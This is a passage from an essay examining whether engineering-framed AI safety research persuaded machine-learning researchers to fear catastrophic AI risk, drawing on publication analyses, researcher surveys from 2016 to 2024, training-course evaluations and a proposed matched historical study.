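Conference reviewers judge whether a method is new and whether the experiments support it. A sentence about human extinction adds nothing they can check, and it gives a sceptical reviewer something to object to. A worried author therefore has a reason to delete it, even without a deliberate strategy like the one Hendrycks described. The habit may also sustain itself. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* includes a model in which a reviewer's taste depends on the papers they have written, with accepted papers counting for more. If real reviewers behave this way, those whose own papers were accepted without mentioning catastrophe will find it natural that others leave it out too.

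As a result, safety papers seldom discuss the dangers many of their authors fear. Of the 2,182 papers Silva identified, only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Of all 2,182 abstracts, 37% described no harm. Silva concludes that research on catastrophic risk is almost absent from the field's peer-reviewed papers.

But the largest group, 761 papers, was about interpretability, which people study for very different reasons. One researcher may fear that an AI might deceive its makers, and another may want to know why a classifier confuses dogs with wolves, but the abstracts of their papers could be almost identical.

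Authors can also publish their results and their reasons in different places. Kirchner and co-authors gathered 707 papers from arXiv, where researchers post preprints, and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing alignment research. They found that theoretical work tended to go to the forum and applied work to arXiv. A coder who skipped the forum would therefore miss much of the discussion of what advanced AI might do.

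### Agreeing on a problem without agreeing on why it matters

A paper may also leave out catastrophe because its authors disagree about it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow a term from constitutional law, "incompletely theorised agreement", for cases where people agree on what to do without settling why. They recommend such agreements when the underlying dispute looks intractable and the shared practical problem is urgent, and credit them with helping to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They apply the idea to AI policy, where people who worry about present harms and people who worry about the distant future might support the same rules on military AI or disinformation.

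Two researchers might write a paper together about distributional shift for different reasons. One wants hospital software to detect when a scan is unlike any in its training data. The other fears a superhuman system that behaves well in training and badly everywhere else. They can agree on every experiment, and the introduction will give the reasons both accept, perhaps only that unexpected failures are harmful, so someone classifying the paper would learn nothing about where they differ.

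Stix and Maas describe a dispute over whether the failures of current AI systems are small-scale examples of the difficulties advanced AI would cause, or whether that is an unwarranted extrapolation. To convert a researcher, the accident framing would have to change their answer to this question, or at least get them to consider it. People can work together under an incompletely theorised agreement without considering it.

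Stix and Maas warn that agreeing too early on what to do can cut short conversations that would have changed people's minds. If so, the engineering framing may even have kept some sceptics from changing their minds, because they could work with worried colleagues for years without arguing about extinction. Stix and Maas also warn that such agreements may break down when circumstances change. Two people who had worked together on making classifiers more robust might discover in 2023 that only one of them wanted to pause the training of larger models. When that person spoke up, an outside observer might mistake it for a change of mind.

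### How a few silent researchers distort the count

The test can fail even if only a moderate share of the researchers who were already worried kept quiet about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 200 entrants were already worried about catastrophe, and half of them said so in or before their first safety paper. Suppose also that the engineering framing then persuaded 12 of the other 120, none of whom had mentioned catastrophe by the time of that paper, and that some years later everyone who is worried says so openly.

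| Entrants | Number | Early mention of catastrophe | Later concern | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already worried and said so | 40 | Yes | Yes | Already worried |
| Already worried but silent | 40 | No | Yes | Convert |
| Persuaded by the framing | 12 | No | Yes | Convert |
| Never worried | 108 | No | No | Unworried |

Anyone applying the test would count 52 entrants as converts, but 40 of them (77%) had been worried all along. The framing would appear to have persuaded 26% of the entrants, when it persuaded only the other 12, or 6%.

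More careful reading would help, but it would have to be very thorough. If old blog posts and appendices showed that 68 of the 80 were already worried, the other 12 would still be miscounted as converts. The example has only 12 real converts, so half of the reported conversions would be false. It also leaves out people persuaded by ChatGPT, who would look the same as people persuaded by the framing.

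If the 40 people who mentioned catastrophe early meant it, and the framing had not already persuaded them, then at least 20% of the entrants were already worried. The test is therefore better for estimating the minimum share who were already worried than for counting the people the framing persuaded.

### Studies of the whole literature

No large study of publications has applied this test, but several have done parts of it. Roytburg and Miller used 216 keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified each paper by the proportion of its keywords from each field, then mapped who had written papers with whom. They found that 83.1% of the ties joined authors in the same category. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher could be linked through five or fewer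 co-author ties, compared with 21.5% when the category labels were shuffled at random.

Safety and ethics researchers evidently work in fairly separate circles, but the split doesn't divide people by whether they fear a catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller included "reward hacking" among their safety keywords, which they drew partly from surveys organised around the five problems in the 2016 paper. Someone who uses the vocabulary of the accident framing will therefore tend to count as a safety researcher, whatever they expect from AI.

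The study also begins too late for the first-paper test. For someone who entered in 2017, it could include only papers from their third year or later. It doesn't cover preprints, and the network leaves out everyone with only one paper in the collection, which removes 78% of the 20,690 authors and probably many newcomers. These choices make sense for studying collaboration, but they leave out much of what we would need to know about how people entered.

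Kirchner and co-authors cover the informal writing that conference studies miss, but they too classify work by subject. The most prolific author in their "agent alignment" cluster is S. Levine, presumably the Berkeley roboticist Sergey Levine. Research on how robots learn goals can be relevant to alignment whether or not its author sees it as a way to prevent a disaster.

Newer work shows that researchers could trace careers on a much larger scale. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* follows the topics of 3.7 million authors with at least two papers, and models who moves into AI using factors such as career length and standing in the field. The same method could find when people moved into safety, if researchers could agree on which papers count as safety research, but it would not show what those people were worried about.

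Judging what researchers believe from their papers still takes close reading. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) started from four influential papers and scored the philosophical positions of 94 papers by hand. The scores cover assumptions about value, so they provide little evidence about views on catastrophe, and influential papers are not a random sample of what entrants write. But the approach could be extended to entrants' early work. If each of 200 entrants had ten early papers and posts, a team would have to read about 2,000 documents, which is a lot of work but not impossible.

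Software might do some of that reading, though probably not the hardest part. When Silva had two language models code the same abstracts, they agreed closely on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, with a kappa of 0.89 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa fell to 0.46 on whether that concern was a main goal or only a side note. That figure overstates the disagreement, because kappa tends to be low when most papers get the same label, and a measure less affected by this was 0.79. Still, the models agreed less on how much a concern mattered to a paper than on the paper's subject, and it would be harder again to tell whether an author privately fears extinction.

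### Did worried colleagues persuade them?

Another way to look for conversions is to check whether people become worried after writing papers with worried colleagues. Suppose a robustness researcher collaborates in 2018 with someone who has written about extinction, and expresses the same fear in 2020. This order of events suggests that the colleague persuaded the researcher, but it would be the same if they had chosen to work together because they already thought alike.

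In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate the difficulty with two friends, Ian and Joey. If Joey jumps off a bridge and Ian jumps too, Joey may have inspired him. They may also have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they both like roller coasters, which appeal to the same taste for thrills. Or the bridge may be collapsing under them both. Similarly, the release of GPT-3 might have alarmed two AI researchers without either influencing the other.

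The taste for thrills is the biggest problem, because nobody has measured it. In AI safety, the equivalent might be a willingness to take strange arguments seriously. If people with this trait tend both to work together and to become worried, one person's fear will predict a co-author's later fear even if they never discuss it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the people with the trait eventually express concern about catastrophe and nobody else does, and that 80% of researchers with a worried co-author have the trait, compared with 10% of other researchers. Then 40% of those with a worried co-author will eventually express concern, compared with 5% of the others. Having a worried co-author would seem to make people eight times as likely to become worried, although in this example it has no effect.

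Knowing who spoke first does not solve the problem, because people with the same trait may speak up at different times. Adjusting for everything on a CV does not solve it either, unless the CV captures the trait that matters. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread among friends, which adjusted for 46 characteristics of the users and their networks. They point out that any unmeasured trait that affected both friendship and interest in the service could still make influence look stronger than it was.

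They also show how a belief can become typical of a group by chance. In a simulation, they randomly assigned one of two options to each member of two loosely connected clusters, then repeatedly had someone copy a neighbour. After 3,000 rounds, one option had become associated with one cluster, though nothing about that cluster favoured it, and the association could reverse within a single run. If fears about AI spread this way, people who work on reward hacking could become more worried than people who work on fairness just because of whom they talk to. The reward hacking researchers would really have changed their minds, but the engineering problems would only have brought them into a group where worry spread.

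Shalizi and Thomas think researchers could distinguish influence from the tendency of similar people to form ties if they can measure the traits that lead people either to form those ties or to adopt a belief. In AI safety, the most useful measurement would be what each person thought about catastrophe before the collaboration began, but their early papers tend to leave this out.

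## What surveys of AI researchers can show about changing views

Surveyors can ask researchers what they expect from advanced AI and promise them confidentiality, so someone who would never mention extinction in a conference paper has less reason to hide the worry. Several teams have asked AI researchers such questions since 2016. Their results suggest that many researchers thought there was some chance of disaster before the accident framing existed, but show very little about who changed their mind afterwards.

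### Opinion in the spring of 2016

The closest thing to a baseline in Open Philanthropy's records is its 25 conversations with AI researchers outside its circle, in which it met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. Karnofsky wrote that about three-quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest were students or junior researchers. But the conversations were confidential and often short, and he published only general impressions, so nobody outside Open Philanthropy can go back to the same people and check whether they later became more worried.

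Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey at almost the same time, among researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that 352 researchers answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Most of them probably replied before the paper came out, near the end of that period. Grace's team asked them to assume that people would eventually build machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

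That is a high figure for a field that had supposedly dismissed the subject, but it may not reflect much thought. Most of the researchers Karnofsky's organisation talked to had hardly considered the risk, and such people would still enter a number on a questionnaire. Someone who types "5" after ten seconds looks the same in the data as someone who has worried for years. If the first person later read the 2016 paper, thought hard about where reward hacking might lead and settled on 5% again, a survey would miss the change. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that researchers needed the engineering framing before they could take the possibility of a catastrophe seriously at all.

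### The later surveys

| Fielded | Answers | What researchers were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2016 | 352 | Chance that machines better than people at every task prove "extremely bad" for humanity | Median 5% |
| From September 2019 | 373 | Much the same, mostly with a milder definition of the machines | Median 2% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Half gave 5% or more |
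| June to July 2024 | 3,718 | The one thing about AI that worries them most | 3% named existential risk |
| Published 2025 | 111 | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, and about 20% responded. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than in the earlier survey. The fall may not reflect a change in views, because most respondents were considering machines that beat the typical worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is less drastic than machines that beat everyone at everything. But there is no sign in these figures that fear of catastrophe grew in the three years after the accident framing appeared.

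Support for safety research appeared to grow. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), which covers other parts of the 2019 survey, reports that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in 2016. The definition of safety also changed between the two surveys. The 2016 examples included research on "long-term existential risks from AI systems". The 2019 examples were making algorithms interpretable, making systems robust to distributional shift and hostile inputs, and ensuring that a system does what its operator intends.

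So the 2016 respondents were judging a definition of the field that explicitly included extinction, while the 2019 respondents were judging one very close to the accident framing. Researchers may have come to value safety work more, or they may have just preferred the engineering description. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may explain the difference. Under either explanation, support for safety work rose without a rise in fear of extinction, as we would expect if the framing made the work respectable but converted few people.

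Respondents' ratings of particular problems fit this too. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave 2.58 to the safety of autonomous vehicles and 2.57 to preventing critical failures, such as a regional power outage lasting several days, compared with 2.35 for making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values".

The best-known figure comes from the third poll of the field by Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. The median was also 5% in 2016, though the question was worded differently. Opinion may still have changed, because a median can stay at 5% while a growing minority moves to 20% or 50%.

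O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues’ *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) seems at first to contradict this. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%).

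But someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which they can already see. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2%) and human disempowerment (1%). Each answer could fall into up to three categories, so the share who named any of these fears could be as high as about 10%, which is close to the figure for malicious use.

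Asking people to weigh AI's risks against its benefits can also hide how afraid they are. In the same survey, 87% thought that the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a study by Bao and co-authors of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. A researcher with that view could say that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks and still be very afraid.

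### How an average can rise when few people change their minds

Even if surveyors had asked the same question in the same words every time and found a clear rise in the share of worried researchers, the rise could have come mostly from new people. AI research has grown enormously, and surveyors who return to conference authors every few years reach a different group. A third of the 2019 respondents were still doing their doctorates, and many of those were probably undergraduates when the 2016 paper came out.

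Here is an example with invented numbers. At first, 10 of 100 researchers are worried. Some years later all 100 are still in the field, and 12 of them are worried. Another 100 have joined, of whom 38 are worried. The worried share is now 50 out of 200, or 25%, a rise of 15 percentage points. If *n* is the newcomers' share of the field, the rise splits into two parts:

rise = (1 − *n*) × (stayers now − stayers before) + *n* × (newcomers now − stayers before)

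With these numbers, the 15-point change is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 28, or 1 + 14. Changed minds among the original researchers account for one point, and newcomers for the other 14. If 25 of the original 100 and 25 of the newcomers had been worried instead, the average would have been the same, but each group would have contributed 7.5 points.

However, selection may not account for all 14 points, because the framing could have changed some newcomers' minds before they joined the field. The one point from the original researchers could also be the net result of changes in both directions. Splitting the rise this way shows how much came from each group, but not what caused it.

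Average concern among researchers can also rise without anyone changing their mind if the unworried ones leave the field for well-paid jobs where they no longer publish.

### Sixty-eight people who answered twice

Asking the same people again avoids this problem. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 respondents from 2016, which they believed nobody had done before in a survey about AI progress. Of the 84 who replied, 68 had answered the question about long-run effects both times. They were given the original definition of the machines, so their two answers are comparable.

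The answers were also unusually well timed. Most of the first ones probably came before the 2016 paper and the second ones more than three years after it, but before GPT-3 or ChatGPT could have alarmed anyone. If the accident framing had made many established researchers fear a catastrophe, we should see it in these answers.

Zhang and colleagues scored each person's outlook from +2 (certain that the effect would be extremely good) to −2 (certain that it would be extremely bad). The average was 0.478 in 2016 and had fallen by only 0.006 by 2019.

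This score can easily miss conversions. The standard error of the change was 0.092, so the true average change could plausibly have been as much as 0.18 in either direction. Suppose a third of the 68 had each moved 20 percentage points of probability from "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad". Each of their scores would fall by 0.4, but the group's average would fall by only about 0.13, which is within the margin of error. Someone who became both more hopeful and more fearful, by moving probability from the middle to both extremes, might not change their score at all.

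So the result doesn't support the idea that the framing converted established researchers, but it can't rule out a fair number of conversions either. It would be more useful to know how many of the 68 raised their own estimate of an extremely bad outcome, and by how much, which the team could work out from the paired answers. Even then, 68 volunteers out of 352 might not be typical, and a rise would not show that the framing caused it.

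### Does learning about safety make people worry?

Another approach is to compare people who know a lot about safety with people who don't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. In the results, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", though the abstract gives 78%. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Apparently quite a few respondents think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks but aren't very concerned themselves.

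Field also asked how well respondents knew several ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the results that figure is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

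In Field's survey, people who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, teaching researchers about safety should make them more worried, and the accident framing could have been their introduction to the subject.

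But concern can also lead researchers to read about AI safety. The term "instrumental convergence" is used mostly by people who fear advanced AI, and a researcher who finds the subject silly has little reason to learn it. Similarly, people who know the astrological term "Saturn return" are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but we wouldn't conclude that astronomers are sceptical because they haven't read enough about it.

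Something else may cause both the worry and the familiarity with safety terms, such as a taste for strange arguments, or friends in effective altruism who pass on both. Part of the link in this survey could also come from how Field found the respondents. The safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, knew the terms far better than the rest. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

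Only about 26 respondents knew scalable oversight fairly well, and about four of them agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all ten safety researchers were among the 26 and none of them agreed, then four of the other 16 did, or 25%. Excluding the safety researchers, who already worked on the problem, would then shrink the gap with the less familiar respondents from 26 percentage points to 16.

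One part of the survey did test whether reading causes concern. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages and asked for their opinions before and after reading it. Three passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. A few minutes of reading is much weaker exposure than a year of working on safety, so this is only mild evidence against the first explanation.

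### Who answers, and who writes the questions

All of these surveys depend on the minority who reply. The response rate was about 14% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 10% for Field's, and 7.6% for the one by O'Donovan and colleagues. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and that 20% of the worried ones reply but only 8% of the others do. The survey would receive 20 worried replies and 72 unworried ones, giving an estimate that 22% of the field is worried when the true figure is 10%. If worried researchers were more likely to reply in one year than in another, the results would also show a change in views that had not happened.

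Zhang and colleagues compared their respondents with a random sample of 446 non-respondents. A third of the respondents were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of the other group, and their work was less widely cited. The authors saw no worrying level of bias overall, but they could compare only public facts such as jobs and citations, not opinions about catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation to the 2023 survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract more junior people, and the 2019 figures suggest she was right.

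Other researchers objected to the questions. Tom Dietterich read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to take part, because many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build machines able to outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, complaining that the survey never specified how extinction would happen.

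Dietterich's refusal is also notable because he had won one of the 2015 safety grants. More than eight years later, he was still objecting to the focus on how much people should worry and calling for careful analysis of each risk. He may have private fears, but engineering work on accidents doesn't seem to have gradually led him to predict human extinction.

The critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funds from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. O'Donovan and colleagues noted the organisation's focus on existential risk when they criticised the survey's design. They argued that asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides their uncertainty.

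Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs were "more all over the place than people think". Her team had tried to answer earlier complaints about small samples by inviting more people from more conferences. But Mitchell noted that the main conferences on AI ethics were still missing.

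The funding is a reason for caution, but it doesn't seem to determine the answers. The 2019 survey, also supported by Open Philanthropy, produced the lowest estimate of extinction risk in the series. The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues found that even a neutral change affected the forecasts. Researchers predicted human-level AI sooner when asked for the year by which it would be 50% likely than when asked how likely it would be within a given number of years.

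A slanted question does less harm to a measurement of changing views than a question whose wording changes between surveys. If the wording adds three points to everyone's estimate each time, the difference between two years is unaffected. Critics are right to ask for better questions, but answers to an improved question can't be compared with earlier ones.

### Did anyone ask about the accident framing?

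None of these teams reports asking respondents whether they had read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, or whether they first encountered safety as an engineering problem. Without those answers, even accurate data on who is worried cannot show whether the worry is connected to the engineering framing.

The survey questions about familiarity come closest to showing whether the framing changed researchers' views. Scalable oversight is one of the five problems in the 2016 paper, and 63% of the academics in Field's sample had never heard of it or knew only the name. The paper evidently hadn't made that problem widely known among them, but they could have met the engineering framing through another of the five, such as robustness or safe exploration. Those who knew the term could have learned it from later work or from friends who feared a catastrophe.

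In 2019, Zhang and colleagues defined safety research in engineering terms and then immediately asked respondents how familiar they were with it. Only 3% chose the lowest of five levels, and 15% chose the highest, for which the survey gave the example of having worked on the topic. Respondents more familiar with safety research wanted safety to have only slightly more priority. Each step up in familiarity was associated with an increase of 0.1 on a scale from −2 to 2. Gender made a larger difference, as men scored almost half a point lower than other respondents when background and familiarity were held constant.

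That comparison concerns support for safety research, not fear of catastrophe. The same people also estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome, and Zhang and colleagues used both answers to try to explain forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. They could check whether researchers who knew the engineering version of safety gave extinction a higher probability. The team promised respondents privacy, which encouraged frank answers but prevents it from releasing the full data, so outsiders can't run this check.

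## Before-and-after measurements, and a study that could isolate the framing

The surveys of AI researchers could not connect anyone's worry to what that person had read or been taught. People who run courses and experiments know what they taught, and some have asked participants how their views changed. But most of them taught the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe alongside the engineering, so either could explain a change in views.

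### What courses have measured

In the summer of 2021, a Cambridge effective altruism group ran an online seminar called AGI Safety Fundamentals for 168 people, who discussed readings in groups of about five for seven weeks. Of the 83 who filled in the feedback form, 42% said they had become more concerned about AI risk, 5% said less concerned and 49% reported no change. About 35 people, roughly a fifth of those who started, therefore reported becoming more concerned.

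The organisers asked about this only at the end, so the answers rely on participants remembering their earlier views. The seminar was also quite unlike the accident framing. The organisers wanted participants to understand why AI's current path could be catastrophic, and a few participants found the readings too philosophical and asked for more on current machine learning. Some participants described changing their minds about how tractable the problem was. One had stopped thinking of AI safety as "hard-to-take-seriously terminator scenarios" and now saw a real research programme.

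The ML Safety Scholars programme of 2022 looks more like a test of the accident framing. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety paid students, mostly undergraduates, to spend five weeks on machine learning and deep learning, then three on safety. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 44 of the 63 graduates said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite. Another 41 students had dropped out. Including them would lower the share from 70% to 42% if none had come to think safety more important.

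But these students also learned about catastrophe. They read Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and could attend a talk by Karnofsky. Hendrycks had designed the safety part of the programme as a public course, and *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* describes its purposes as introducing empirical safety research and explaining existential risk. Most of the graduates weren't newcomers either, since 66% had already read a book on AI safety and 90% had some earlier contact with effective altruism or AI safety, which leaves about six people with no such contact. Woodside tested whether answers varied with gender, class year and region, but we would learn more about conversion from the answers of those six.

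An evaluation of another course tracked careers, so it didn't rely on anyone's memory of an old opinion. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* compares what 342 people wrote when they applied to the course with what they were doing about two years later. The number working on AI safety rose from 18 to 123. Of the 105 who had entered the field, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot Impact believes most of them would not be working on safety without the course.

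So four in five of the new entrants had chosen the field before the course began. The other 20 are the most likely to have changed their minds, but we don't know whether they did so about the danger, the chance of doing useful work or the appeal of the job. The release of ChatGPT between their applications and the follow-up may also have influenced them. Tracing the careers of the roughly 108 applicants who received no offer would show how many entered the field anyway.

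By 2024 BlueDot Impact was running a later version of the course, with sessions on robustness and on the inner workings of neural networks. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that most of the participants the organisers interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. But a common failure was "participants failing to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks", and some facilitators thought the course had not made clear enough that it focused on these risks. This is an organiser's impression, and a third of participants had stopped attending by the eighth session. Still, it suggests that people can learn a good deal of safety engineering without starting to fear a catastrophe, even when their teachers want them to.

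ARENA, a five-week bootcamp in London, comes closest to teaching engineering alone. Its participants build neural networks, study what happens inside language models, train systems by reward and design tests of what models can do. In May and June 2026, 26 of the 27 participants completed the programme and answered surveys at its start and end. Their average confidence that technical safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10.

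However, ARENA selects people partly for how likely they are to pursue safety rather than general AI development. Eight of the 26 came from safety work or fellowships, and six had secured full-time safety jobs before the programme began. Its main results concern skills and careers, so the rise in confidence doesn't show whether anyone became more worried.

*Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work?*, by an evaluation specialist new to the field, audits 17 such programmes and concludes that the field funds them without knowing whether they work. It argues that cheap retrospective studies are possible. One could compare accepted and rejected applicants, as with the funding cut-off in the 2015 grant competition. But nearly all these applicants chose a course with "safety" or "alignment" in its name, so even a good comparison would mostly measure the effect of training on people who were already interested.

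### Experiments with the arguments themselves

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, spent 35 minutes in conversation with a host who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares (2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

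About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because people chose between broad ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept the same answer. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down, with an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two moved down and none moved up.

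An hour of argument about extinction may noticeably shift newcomers' views, at least immediately afterward. There was no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more fear after such a talk. The audience was also far from typical, with a median estimate on arrival ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer exchange between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and it published the results in 2024. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. For eight weeks both groups read background material, debated online and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this.

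The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried camp's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the worried camp lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Without a third group that made forecasts but took no part in the debate, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the news.

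Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the sceptics barely changed their views, since each camp could summarise the other's arguments well. But the institute had chosen participants because they disagreed strongly, and most of the sceptics were highly skilled forecasters with no particular stake in machine learning. A doctoral student who has never thought about the question could be much easier to persuade.

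Field's survey did have a comparison group, because it assigned its four readings at random. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the baseline, was a *Wired* article called "A New Trick Could Block the Malicious Use of AI". Judging by its title, the article was about a technical safeguard, so the baseline, which was meant to have no effect, was the reading most like the engineering framing.

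The lack of a clear effect is weak evidence, because only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, comparing final answers would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Accounting for each person's earlier answer would help, but not enough to detect a modest effect.

| Measurement | What participants encountered | Who answered | Comparison group | Result |
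|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2021 | Safety research and the case for catastrophe | 83 of 168 | None | 42% said they were more concerned |
| Woodside, 2022 | Machine learning, safety engineering and existential risk | 63 of about 104 | None | 44 thought safety more important |
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 | Alignment | 342 careers traced | None | 105 entered the field, of whom 85 had planned to |
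| ARENA, 2026 | Mostly engineering | 26 of 27 | None | Career confidence rose from 7.4 to 8.7 |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | The case for catastrophe, with counterarguments | 89 of about 180 | None | Mean estimate rose 6 points |
| Forecasting exchange, 2023 | Arguments from both sides | 22 | None outside the debate | Sceptics barely moved, and the worried fell 5 points |
| Field | One short passage | 87 of 111 | Random, with a baseline article | No clear effect |

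None of these measurements compared fear of catastrophe between people who had seen the engineering problems alone and similar people who had not seen them. Two studies could better isolate the effect of the framing, one using old documents and the other new volunteers.

### Going back to 2016

The historical study would start with a list of everyone who first published on machine learning safety between July 2016 and the end of 2018. The investigators would have to write down what counts as safety before looking anyone up, and should probably try both a broad and a narrow definition. They would then match each entrant with someone who did not publish on safety in those years but had the same career stage, subfield and kind of employer. The two should also have a similar amount of public writing, since people who write more have more chances to reveal a worry.

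For each pair, assistants would collect everything the two people had written or said publicly before the entrant's first safety paper, including blog posts, talks and interviews. They would remove the names, shuffle the documents and give them to coders, who would grade each statement from open dismissal to clear concern. As with first papers, coders should read appendices and informal writing as well as abstracts. They should separately grade views on the chance of catastrophe, the usefulness of present work and its priority. Steinhardt's 2015 essay would probably count as tentative concern about catastrophe, and coders might well disagree about Amodei's 2013 remarks to MIRI.

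The coders must not know who later entered the field or signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Someone who knows how a career turned out can easily read early signs of fear into an ambiguous sentence. The coders would recognise some well-known people anyway, so the researchers should check whether the results hold without those people.

The main baseline should stop in June 2016, because anything written later might already reflect the influence of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Other coders would then grade what the same people said up to the end of 2019, before GPT-3 could have alarmed them, and again after 2023. The researchers could then calculate how much more concern had grown among entrants than among their matches:

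extra rise = (entrants later − entrants before) − (matches later − matches before)

With invented figures, the three main explanations would look like this:

| Explanation | Worried entrants, before and later | Worried matches, before and later | Extra rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion after entry | 20% → 45% | 15% → 20% | 20 points |
| Selection | 55% → 60% | 15% → 20% | 0 points |
| Shared outside cause | 20% → 45% | 15% → 40% | 0 points |

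If selection is the cause, the gap in concern between the entrants and the other group exists from the start and stays about the same. A shared outside cause, such as rapid progress in AI, raises concern in both groups, while persuasion raises it mainly among the entrants.

Even an extra rise of 20 points would not prove that the engineering framing persuaded anyone. New entrants also gained worried colleagues and may have paid more attention to news about AI, and either could have raised their concern. A study could compare people who started with the five problems in the 2016 paper with people who entered through MIRI's mathematics or another route. If the framing mattered, concern should have grown more among those who started with the five problems. The evidence would be stronger if that growth came before they joined a group where most people were already worried. The study could also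 check whether entrants' concern was already rising faster than their matches' between 2013 and 2016, since the paper can't have started a trend that came before it.

The matched researchers could have read the paper too. If it alarmed some of them, as economics classes seem to have changed students majoring in other subjects, the extra rise would understate the paper's effect.

### People who left no record

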